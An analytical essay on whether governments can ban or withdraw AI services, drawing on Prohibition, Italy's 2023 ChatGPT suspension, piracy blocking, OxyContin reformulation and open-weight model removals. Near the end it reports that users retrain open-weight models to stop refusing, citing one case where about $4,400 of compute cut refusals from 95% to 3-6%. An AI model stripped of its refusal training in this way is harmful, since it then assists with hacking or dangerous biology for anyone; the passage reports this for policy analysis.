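Despite this spending, the police force was not very good. Most agents in 1920 earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and in 1921 turnover among enforcement staff was 96%. By June 1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for offences such as bribery, extortion and theft. The Wickersham Commission estimated that organised smugglers at sea could make a profit if one boatload in five got through. To make this smuggling unprofitable, the government would have had to stop more than four fifths of the boats, while guarding nearly 19,000 miles of coast and land border.

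Prohibition also strained the federal courts. From 1904 to 1917, prosecutors brought an average of 17,269 new federal criminal cases a year. From 1921 to 1933, they averaged 75,400 a year, of which nearly two thirds were Prohibition cases, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*. Congress increased the number of trial judgeships by 46%, which was not nearly enough. New cases fell from 82,675 in fiscal year 1933 to 34,152 in fiscal year 1934, when repeal took effect.

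Prosecutors coped by offering light sentences in exchange for guilty pleas, which accounted for more than eight ninths of convictions in the year to June 1930. Across the federal courts, 41% of convictions led to some form of imprisonment, but in three congested city districts only 4% to 6% did. The Wickersham Commission complained that this let criminal organisations treat their employees' punishment as an overhead. F in the formula above had become small because the courts were so busy.

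Enforcement also reduced privacy for people who were not selling alcohol. As the Federal Judicial Center recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in 1925 that police could search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to think it contained alcohol, and in 1928 that they could tap a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant. Later law reversed the wiretapping ruling, but American police still rely on the ruling about car searches.

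Spending on alcohol is a better test of whether demand was inelastic than these costs, which are only indirect evidence. Thornton reports that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before, even though they drank less. The model predicts this for an inelastic product, but the evidence is fairly weak because prices in general had also risen.

### How well does this apply to AI?

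Many AI services are free, so a ban cannot do much to their price. It acts mainly by inconveniencing users, who have to find another chatbot, get around a block or settle for something worse. This is better than Prohibition in one respect, because smugglers don't profit from the time users spend looking for a substitute.

Getting around a block still takes users' time. If five million people kept using a blocked chatbot and each spent ten extra minutes a month getting to it, they would lose more than 800,000 hours a month, and the ban would have prevented none of their use. The inconvenience would also put off casual users first. The people most attached to a companion would probably be the last to give it up, and they may be the ones the ban was supposed to protect. The share of users who give up rather than get around a block varies a great deal from case to case.

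The available estimates of price elasticity for paid AI come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many different models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run elasticity at just above one in size. At exactly −1, the threshold in the model is zero, so enforcement would be worthwhile only if the last use did more harm than good. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that demand was inelastic overall, although hobbyists were very sensitive to cost. Neither estimate is much of a guide to demand for companion chatbots, because a programmer who switches models to save money is in a different position from someone who would lose a friend.

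The model also assumes that sellers hide from the police. OpenAI and Google cannot hide, and they have too much other business to lose by defying a court. A government can close a service run by such a company through legal action, without police raids. However, most of the legal alcohol industry obeyed the law too, and Becker and colleagues point out that firms better at evading or bribing the police replaced it. The long-run cost of enforcing an AI ban likewise depends on who would replace the companies that comply.

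Replacements are becoming easier to find. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration in the market for AI models by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. That index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly like going from two equal-sized companies to five. The study also found that the price of using a model had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of similar ability.

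Cheap copying also weakens confiscation, one of the police's main tools. Seizing whisky hurts a smuggler because whisky costs money to replace. If police seize a computer with an open-weight model on it, the owner loses the computer but can download the model again for almost nothing. In the price formula, c is close to zero, so confiscating the model itself does little, and the government has to rely on penalties and on making suppliers spend more on hiding. Running a model for millions of people is much harder to hide than copying it, because a large service needs computers, customers and usually some way to get paid.

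### Points of control

A *point of control* is a firm or facility that a service needs and a government can command. An AI service usually has several, and they differ in how much an order costs and who it fails to reach.

The developer is the easiest place to start enforcing a ban if it is a large company with assets in the country. It can turn off a hosted service for everyone without the government learning anything about individual users. But an order won't stop developers abroad who ignore it, anonymous operators, or anyone running an open-weight model independently. A full ban also ends lawful use along with harmful use. If the government settles for a partial ban, the company may have to check its users' ages or monitor what they do. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists a June 2026 case against a provider for failing to meet age-check rules, including one for generative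 AI. It withheld the provider's name on public safety grounds, presumably because naming the service would have advertised it.

Small operators often rent computers from large cloud providers. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while Google's sign-in system worked on 53. An order to Amazon and Cloudflare could therefore disrupt most of the sample, but it would miss the other 23 sites, and the 62 could move to a different host. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also found that the infrastructure was highly concentrated, but that operators often run several sites and spread them across jurisdictions, which helps them avoid enforcement.

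If the government names a site, a cloud company can close that site's account without affecting anyone else. Asking the company to find banned services itself is more intrusive, because it would have to inspect what customers run on its computers. Those customers include businesses with confidential data and researchers with a lawful reason to use the same model.

**The app store.** Apple and Google control the main ways to install a phone app, so ordering them to remove one also takes little effort. But installed copies keep working, and if the service has a web version, people can still use it in a browser. Lawful users can't install the app either. If the store has to enforce an age limit instead, it needs to know every customer's age, including the ages of adults who never wanted the restricted app.

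Cutting off payments hurts a service that depends on subscriptions but has little effect on a free one. It can also be hard to enforce. CBS News found that Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify sites, offered PayPal, credit cards and Google Pay as payment options, although online payment services often have policies against such uses. Indicator found that some sites take card payments through intermediaries. ISD reports that some sites, and most bots offering the same service on the messaging app Telegram, accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's own stores and that bypasses the usual payment checks.

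A payment company can drop one merchant cheaply. But if it faces penalties for mistakes, it may also drop lawful services that look similar, such as an adult romance chatbot that involves no real person. Closer checks would also give payment companies more information about what people buy.

In Britain, section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* already allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to ask a court to order payment firms, search engines or advertising networks to stop serving a website or app that persistently breaks the Act. The court has to consider the rights of the service's users as well as those of the companies.

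Advertising may matter as much as payment for small services that people would not otherwise find. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted at least 9,156 advertisements for nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September 2025, despite Meta's commitment not to promote them. Ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits that October, 4% more than six months earlier. Large companies were still hosting the sites, processing their payments and showing their advertisements, so we can infer little from these figures about what would happen if those companies stopped.

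A government can order internet providers to block a service it cannot reach in any other way. Britain treats this as a last resort. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which also covers app stores, Ofcom must show that milder orders did not prevent significant harm, or probably would not. A blocking order must have an end date and, as far as possible, avoid affecting access to other services. Avoiding other services is sometimes difficult because unrelated websites can share an internet address.

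Every internet provider in the country has to apply the block, and it misses people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. A simple block does not require anyone to read people's messages. Stopping VPNs would be more intrusive, because they also protect ordinary business traffic and journalists' sources. Searching cars in the 1920s raised a similar problem, because catching people who evaded the ban meant watching people who had nothing to do with it.

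A government can use more than one of these. If it starts with the developer and moves towards the internet provider only when necessary, most of the burden stays on the company that runs the service. Orders aimed further from that company tend to affect more innocent people.

### Could a government stop the training of new models?

Some proposals would act before a service exists and leave today's services running. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that a US government moratorium would be very hard to enforce, because the government would not raid companies as it did during Prohibition and lacks the staff and technical means to check them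 all. It would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, without a complete list of whom to ask. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect", because data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses.

Brookings also expects an immediate court challenge to a moratorium. No federal or state body clearly had the authority to order one. Congress could pass a law, but the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information, and there is a "good (though untested)" argument that this right covers using lawfully obtained data to train a model. A similar argument might apply to closing a chatbot that adults use to get information, and it might be stronger because they are already receiving information from it.

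The claim about detection is much weaker for the largest models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Finishing a training run at that threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Few companies can assemble that many chips, and those that can have to buy them from a handful of suppliers, find a site and arrange the electricity. A regulator could ask chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities for records instead of relying on developers to report themselves.

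This reply is weaker for smaller models. A training run a hundred times smaller needs only about 290 chips for the same 100 days, which is much easier to overlook in an ordinary data centre. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so more of the models a fixed threshold was meant to catch gradually fall below it. A government could lower the threshold, but then it would have to inspect many more companies and universities doing harmless work.

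## Where do users go when a service is closed to them?

Closing a companion app prevents harm only if its users do something less harmful instead. Some will stop using companion chatbots. Others will sign up with a legal rival, reach the same app through a country where it still runs, or find an offshore provider that ignores the rules. A few may run an open-weight model at home. *Displacement* is the movement of users from a withdrawn service to a substitute, whether legal or illegal.

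### How to count the remaining harm

The *relative harm* of a substitute is its harm per user divided by the withdrawn service's harm per user. A rival app that is half as harmful has a relative harm of 0.5, and an unregulated one that is twice as harmful has a relative harm of 2. The figure is zero for people who simply stop and about 1 for people who reach the same service from abroad.

To find how much harm is left after a withdrawal, multiply the share of users who go to each destination by the relative harm there, and add up the results:

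remaining harm = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Here s is the share of the original users who choose a destination, and r is that destination's relative harm. The result is expressed as a fraction of the original harm.

Take an invented example. A government closes a companion app, and 40% of its users stop using such apps. Another 35% move to a legal rival with a relative harm of 0.5, and the remaining 25% move to an offshore provider with a relative harm of 2. Then

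0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.675

so harm falls to 67.5% of what it was. If the offshore provider has a relative harm of 4 instead, the total is 1.175, and the withdrawal has increased harm by 17.5%. The break-even point is a relative harm of about 3.3. Since 40% of users stop in every version, a regulator who only counted the people who had quit would not notice the difference.

This calculation assumes that the harm was spread evenly among users, which is unlikely. Suppose the 40% who stopped were mostly casual users who suffered only 10% of the original harm, the 35% who chose the rival suffered 30%, and the 25% who went offshore suffered 60%. If the offshore provider's relative harm is again 2, the total becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.35, so the withdrawal increases the harm by 35% instead of reducing it by a third. The formula should therefore use each group's share of the harm,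 rather than its share of users, wherever anyone can estimate it.

The formula also covers only people who were already using the service, so a withdrawal that discourages newcomers will do better over the years than the formula suggests. It also leaves out what users, including those who quit, valued about the app.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy became the first Western country where a regulator's order took ChatGPT offline. A data breach on 20 March affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, the news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Pasquale Stanzione, president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an order temporarily limiting OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. Stanzione used an urgent procedure, and the authority ratified the order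 on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people enough about how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that followed its investigation, adds that ChatGPT gave some inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

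The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, so Italy took a popular service offline without involving internet providers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

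ChatGPT stayed offline from 31 March to 28 April. In mid-April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement on the regulator's website, the conditions covered the information OpenAI gave people, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for processing their data. When OpenAI restored the service, a spokesman said the company had "met or clarified" the regulator's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). DW reported that OpenAI now explained more about its use of data and let users opt out of some of it.

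### What happened to Italian programmers?

Most research on the ban uses GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it publishes a dated record of their work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

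The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install, and only users who had listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that share by about 1.2 percentage points. Two broader measures of their output showed no statistically significant fall, and their total activity on GitHub did not clearly change. The ban had no clear effect on any measure for users who had not listed an organisation.

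Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. This time they found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, but Italians resolved fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that people attach to a project.

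Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on GitHub in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily correct, or had been distracting them.

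Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They counted the projects people started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. Relative to that of similar users in the other two countries, Italian users' output fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over the whole ban. It returned to normal when ChatGPT became available again. Beginners' output fell by about 15%, while more experienced users showed no significant fall.

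One study found that beginners improved and the other that they suffered most. This may be partly because Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly tested whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did in a week. The studies also define beginners differently, as roughly the newest half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. The longer study is better evidence about the ban as a whole, and a loss of 6–9% is more plausible than a loss of half, but the effect on beginners is still unclear.

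None of these figures directly measures how many people stopped using ChatGPT. A programmer whose output stayed the same might have got around the block, found a good substitute or never used ChatGPT. Averages also understate the effect on people who relied on it. For example, if a third of Italian programmers had used ChatGPT for work and only they were affected, a 6.4% average fall across all programmers would mean that the users' output fell by about 19% on average.

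### Where did they go instead?

Italians had few legal alternatives. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) state that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard did not launch in the European Union until July 2023 and Claude did not launch in Europe until May 2024. The second account is more convincing because it gives specific launch dates.

Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid AI tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether they switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by about 5% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. We would expect a smaller fall in the supported languages if some people had switched, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the researchers conclude that few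 did.

There is better evidence that people looked for ways around the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban and then declined over the next three days. They suggest that people searched until they found something that worked. Use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 10% on one measure and hardly changed on another. The timing of the VPN searches casts doubt on Bonabi and colleagues' assumption that few people would have started using a VPN in the first week. If many did so on the first Monday, even the 8.7% figure understates the effect that losing ChatGPT would have had on them.

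*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) analysed 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on X, formerly Twitter. The share with a negative tone rose from 34% before the suspension to 61% during it, then fell back to 36%. In a random sample of 750 posts, 17 gave instructions for getting around the ban, 14 came from people who said they were using a VPN, and 11 advertised other chatbots. "PizzaGPT", a substitute, was among the fastest-rising Google searches connected with ChatGPT.

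The data Bolici and colleagues collected cannot establish their conclusion that bans like this are probably ineffective. They selected posts containing words such as "VPN", "block" and "alternative", so they were bound to find people discussing workarounds. Someone who accepted the ban and went back to a search engine had little reason to post about it.

Figures for VPN downloads need even more caution. Pollicino and De Gregorio's *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* mentions reports of a 400% surge in Italy but does not name the source. Such figures often come from VPN companies, which benefit from the impression that everybody is buying one. A 400% increase also means little without a starting point. If one Italian in 10,000 normally downloads a VPN on a given day, a 400% increase brings the number to five in 10,000. Download figures also include people who never use the VPN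 and leave out people who already had one.

A good count of VPN users would not be enough to tell whether the ban reduced harm. The Garante was trying to protect people's data, but an Italian who used ChatGPT through a VPN gave OpenAI the same conversations as before and also had to trust the VPN company with their internet traffic. For that person, the relative harm was probably a little above 1. Some of the posts that Bolici and colleagues read made this point.

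The order probably did more good through the changes OpenAI made so that it could return, since these applied to every user and lasted beyond April. The legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio argue that the Garante might have won the same changes by talking to the company first. They also criticise the order for not explaining how it weighed people's freedom to use ChatGPT. Talks might have been enough, but OpenAI made the changes within a month of losing access to a large European country, and it might have moved more slowly without that pressure.

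### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

Four weeks is too short to show how people behave once they are used to a restriction. People in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, have faced a much longer one because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. China itself also restricts access to it.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in these countries used ChatGPT anyway by looking for traces of it in preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier averaged the probabilities from four standard statistical methods and labelled an abstract as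 ChatGPT-assisted if the average was above one half.

The researchers tested the detector on abstracts that were not in its training data, and on 70 published papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. It outperformed two widely used commercial detectors. It also wrongly labelled between 2% and 4.5% of preprints posted before ChatGPT's release as ChatGPT-assisted, depending on the server and the group of countries. These errors were not consistently more common in the restricted countries, so they probably do not explain the main result.

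By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. The share was about 22% in preprints from China and 11% in those from countries with legal access. According to the paper's abstract, use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries. This looks like a difference in percentage points, because a relative difference of 7.7% would be only about one point. After adjusting for subject and month, the researchers found a gap of 7.9 points on two biology and medicine servers and 2.2 points on a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computing.

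In the first two months after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of countries. The gap appeared later, but before Baidu's Ernie Bot became generally available in China in September 2023, so legal Chinese chatbots do not fully explain it. They may explain some of the later use, because the data run until early 2024 and the classifier cannot reliably tell one chatbot from another.

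Higher use in restricted countries does not show that restricting ChatGPT makes people use it more. Chinese scientists often have to publish in English, which gives them a strong reason to want writing help, and they might have used ChatGPT even more if it had been legal. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again about two points higher where ChatGPT was restricted. This comparison does not remove other differences between countries such as China and South Korea, including how strongly universities reward publication. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the results for those countries mostly reflect use there.

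The study is still good evidence that a restriction can fail almost completely among people with enough motivation and skill. Bao and colleagues note that a market for workarounds appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. But scientists are unusually well placed to use it. They tend to be comfortable with technology and have colleagues who can help, and a better abstract may advance their careers. Polishing an abstract also takes only a few minutes, so a scientist might put up with a clumsy workaround a few times a year, while someone who talks to a companion every evening would have to use it each time.

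These scientists also never had legal access to ChatGPT, so they did not have to give up a service they already relied on. Withdrawing a service that people rely on might therefore meet more resistance. But people who used it only casually may never look for it again.

### One website or many

Research on pornography and piracy shows more clearly how users move between competing services. Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages in January 2023, and many other US states followed. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from many of the other states. Its competitor XVideos did not comply with the laws.

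In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues found that after states' age-verification laws took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. They estimated these changes by comparing Google data for each state with a weighted combination of states without such a law, choosing the weights so that the combination matched the state's search trend before its law took effect.

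These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from another doesn't show that almost everybody moved to XVideos. If there had been 100 searches for Pornhub and 50 for XVideos before the law, there would be 49 and 74 after it, and the total would fall by 18%. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, since regular users can go straight to a site. Most importantly, the data cannot separate adults from the minors the laws were meant to protect. An adult who dislikes showing identification and a fourteen-year-old who has none may both end up on a site that doesn't require it.

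Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang had better data on individual behaviour. For their 2020 paper *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, they followed the browsing of British internet users as courts ordered internet providers to block websites offering pirated films and television. Providers blocked one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, then 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

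Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its users visited other piracy sites and VPN sites more often. When the courts blocked 53 sites at once, affected users pirated less and increased their use of paid legal services, such as Netflix, by 7–12%. The 2013 blocks had similar results. The blocks all used much the same technical measure, and determined users could have got around any of them. They differed in how hard they made it to find another pirate site, compared with paying a few pounds a month for a legal service.

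Closing a single companion app is more like blocking The Pirate Bay, because users can switch to many similar apps. Users also had alternatives when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but left other chatbots available. A law that covers the whole category should better prevent users from moving to an equally harmful competitor.

But the 2014 blocks also succeeded because Netflix was still available. If a government banned every companion chatbot, it would remove the safer ones along with the most harmful and leave only illegal ones. In the invented example above, if the 35% who chose a legal rival went offshore instead, with a relative harm of 2, the remaining harm would rise from 67.5% to 120%. A ban that leaves a reasonably safe alternative on the market might therefore prevent more harm than a complete one.

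### OxyContin and heroin

The reformulation of OxyContin shows how badly displacement can turn out. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours. Some people crushed the tablets and snorted or injected them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. This withdrawal was carefully targeted at the most dangerous way of using the drug, and patients who swallowed it as prescribed could carry on as before.

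Making OxyContin tablets harder to abuse did reduce misuse of the drug. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, a 2012 letter by Theodore Cicero and colleagues, reports a survey of people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% less than two years later. Of the 103 people questioned in more detail, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new tablets, and two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. The survey found no sign that the change had made anyone stop using opioids, but it would have missed people who had stopped without treatment, because it covered only people entering treatment.

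Heroin is a more dangerous substitute because its strength varies from one purchase to the next, dealers mix it with other substances, and people who inject it risk infection. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power estimated the effect on deaths in their 2019 paper *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Heroin deaths began to rise the month after the new tablets appeared, and they rose faster in places where people had previously had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. For each prescription opioid death that the reformulation prevented, one more person died from heroin. If we count only deaths, the remaining harm in the formula was about 100%.

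At the same time, states were closing clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly, and heroin was becoming easier to get in much of the country. These trends could have raised heroin deaths without any change to OxyContin. In 2018, Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula addressed this problem by comparing states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010. Heroin deaths rose more where misuse had been more common, and the difference appeared soon after the new tablets did. They concluded that the reformulation caused a substantial share of the national increase.

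The longer-term results may be worse. When Powell and Pacula returned to the question in 2021, they found that overdose deaths had continued to grow faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been more common, even though the new tablets should have led fewer people to begin misusing the drug. These included deaths from fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin. They argue that the reformulation gave illegal dealers many new customers and helped their market expand. If so, it also made illegal opioids more dangerous for people who had never taken OxyContin.

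Losing a chatbot is very unlikely to put people in as much danger as switching to heroin, and nobody seems to have measured the relative harm of the apps that a companion's users would move to. But in both cases, users who are too attached to stop may easily find a less scrupulous supplier. For OxyContin users, much safer alternatives to heroin existed. Methadone and buprenorphine, two medicines for opioid dependence, substantially reduce the risk of a fatal overdose, but most Americans who needed them in 2010 were not getting them. Treatment did not expand to match when Purdue introduced its new tablets, so for many people heroin was the easiest replacement to find.

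## Can a model be withdrawn once anyone can download it?

A model on the user's own computer is the substitute for a withdrawn service that a government can do least about. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model never needs a supplier again, whereas a heroin dealer has to keep finding new stock, which the police can seize on the way.

Developers who publish a model's weights can never withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They also permanently lose the ability to monitor use, control who has access and improve the safeguards on every copy. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because a business can build on an open-weight model knowing that no provider can change or retire it. A user who had just lost a hosted companion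 might choose an open-weight model for the same reason.

### What remains after a removal

If a developer deletes a model from its official page, people who downloaded it can still run it offline, where nobody can see what they do with it, and any of them can upload it again. By then other programmers have usually made modified versions, such as compressed ones that run on cheaper computers or retrained ones that no longer refuse requests. Cloud companies that run the model for paying customers have their own copies, which keep working until the companies delete them.

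A hosting site can catch exact copies automatically by computing a short fingerprint of each file. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so this check misses modified versions.

"Removing" an open-weight model can therefore mean three different things. A developer can end official distribution in a minute. Ending convenient access requires the main download sites and cloud hosts to cooperate and to keep looking for new copies. Ending use would mean deleting every private copy, which nobody has a practical way to do.

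Deleting a model from its developer's download page can achieve little. In August 2024, Runway, which had helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from its page on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working, but volunteers put a copy on another Hugging Face page, and programmers could fix their software by changing the address.

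### The Civitai models

In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share image generators, announced that it would ban models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Many users were making fake pornography with these models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Uploaders would have a short time to retrieve their models before they were removed.

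Users organised on the chat service Discord to download as many models as they could and put them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found more than 5,000. Somebody also built a public tool for searching the archive. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the material was still easy to find, including tools for making sexual images of teenage celebrities, although Hugging Face's rules forbid it.

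The removal still had some effect. Earlier that May, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had counted nearly 35,000 such models, most of them on Civitai. If the archive held 5,000 of these, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may cover different files and the archivists may have saved the most popular models first. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of such images, "at least temporarily".

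Private copies are a larger problem. People had downloaded the 35,000 models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of more than 400 times per model. One person can account for several downloads, and many people probably deleted the files or never used them. Even so, a site that takes the models down cannot find the people who still have copies.

Most of these models are small add-on files that teach a general image generator one person's face. Hawkins and colleagues note that someone with a good home computer can make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. Deleting an add-on therefore does little to stop a determined person from making another, as long as the general image generator is still available. It does more to stop people who would use a finished file but would not make their own.

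### How good is the downloadable substitute?

The best downloadable, or open-weight, language model is now only a few months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

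The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also about two to six months behind, so Kimi's result is not a fluke. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

These figures may overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

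The gap in cybersecurity also seems wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI put Z.ai's previous model four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack, but considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

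If a government closed a hosted model today because it was too good at hacking, an open-weight model might match it by next summer. In a similar case, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release in April 2026. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A five-month delay gives developers useful time to repair software, but it does not withdraw the capability.

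The substitute may also be less safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and dangerous-biology tasks it was set. Even when a developer trains a model to refuse, users can undo the training. Doing this to Z.ai's newest model cost an estimated $4,400 in computing and cut refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

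The developer has real control over a model only until anyone can download it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had kept access limited to those partners, it could still have withdrawn the model.

### What would a banned companion's users lose?

For a companion chatbot, a gap of three months hardly matters. The students who told Maples and colleagues that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide were using a chatbot built on GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Today's open-weight models are far more capable, including many that fit on a home computer. If a government banned Replika, its users could download a model that converses better than the one those students used.

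But a replacement model would not know its users, because a hosted companion's memory is stored on the provider's computers and would disappear with the service. European users have a legal right to a copy of their data and could feed old conversations into a new model, but the model might still handle them badly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a test of how well models find several facts scattered through a very long text, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Someone with two years of evening conversations would probably notice the difference. The report adds that Moonshot concedes its own model trails in conversational polish.

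Hardware is another obstacle, at least for the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, still nearly sixty times the memory of a large home graphics card (24 gigabytes). Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate of $30,000 for the equipment a company needs to run such models itself.

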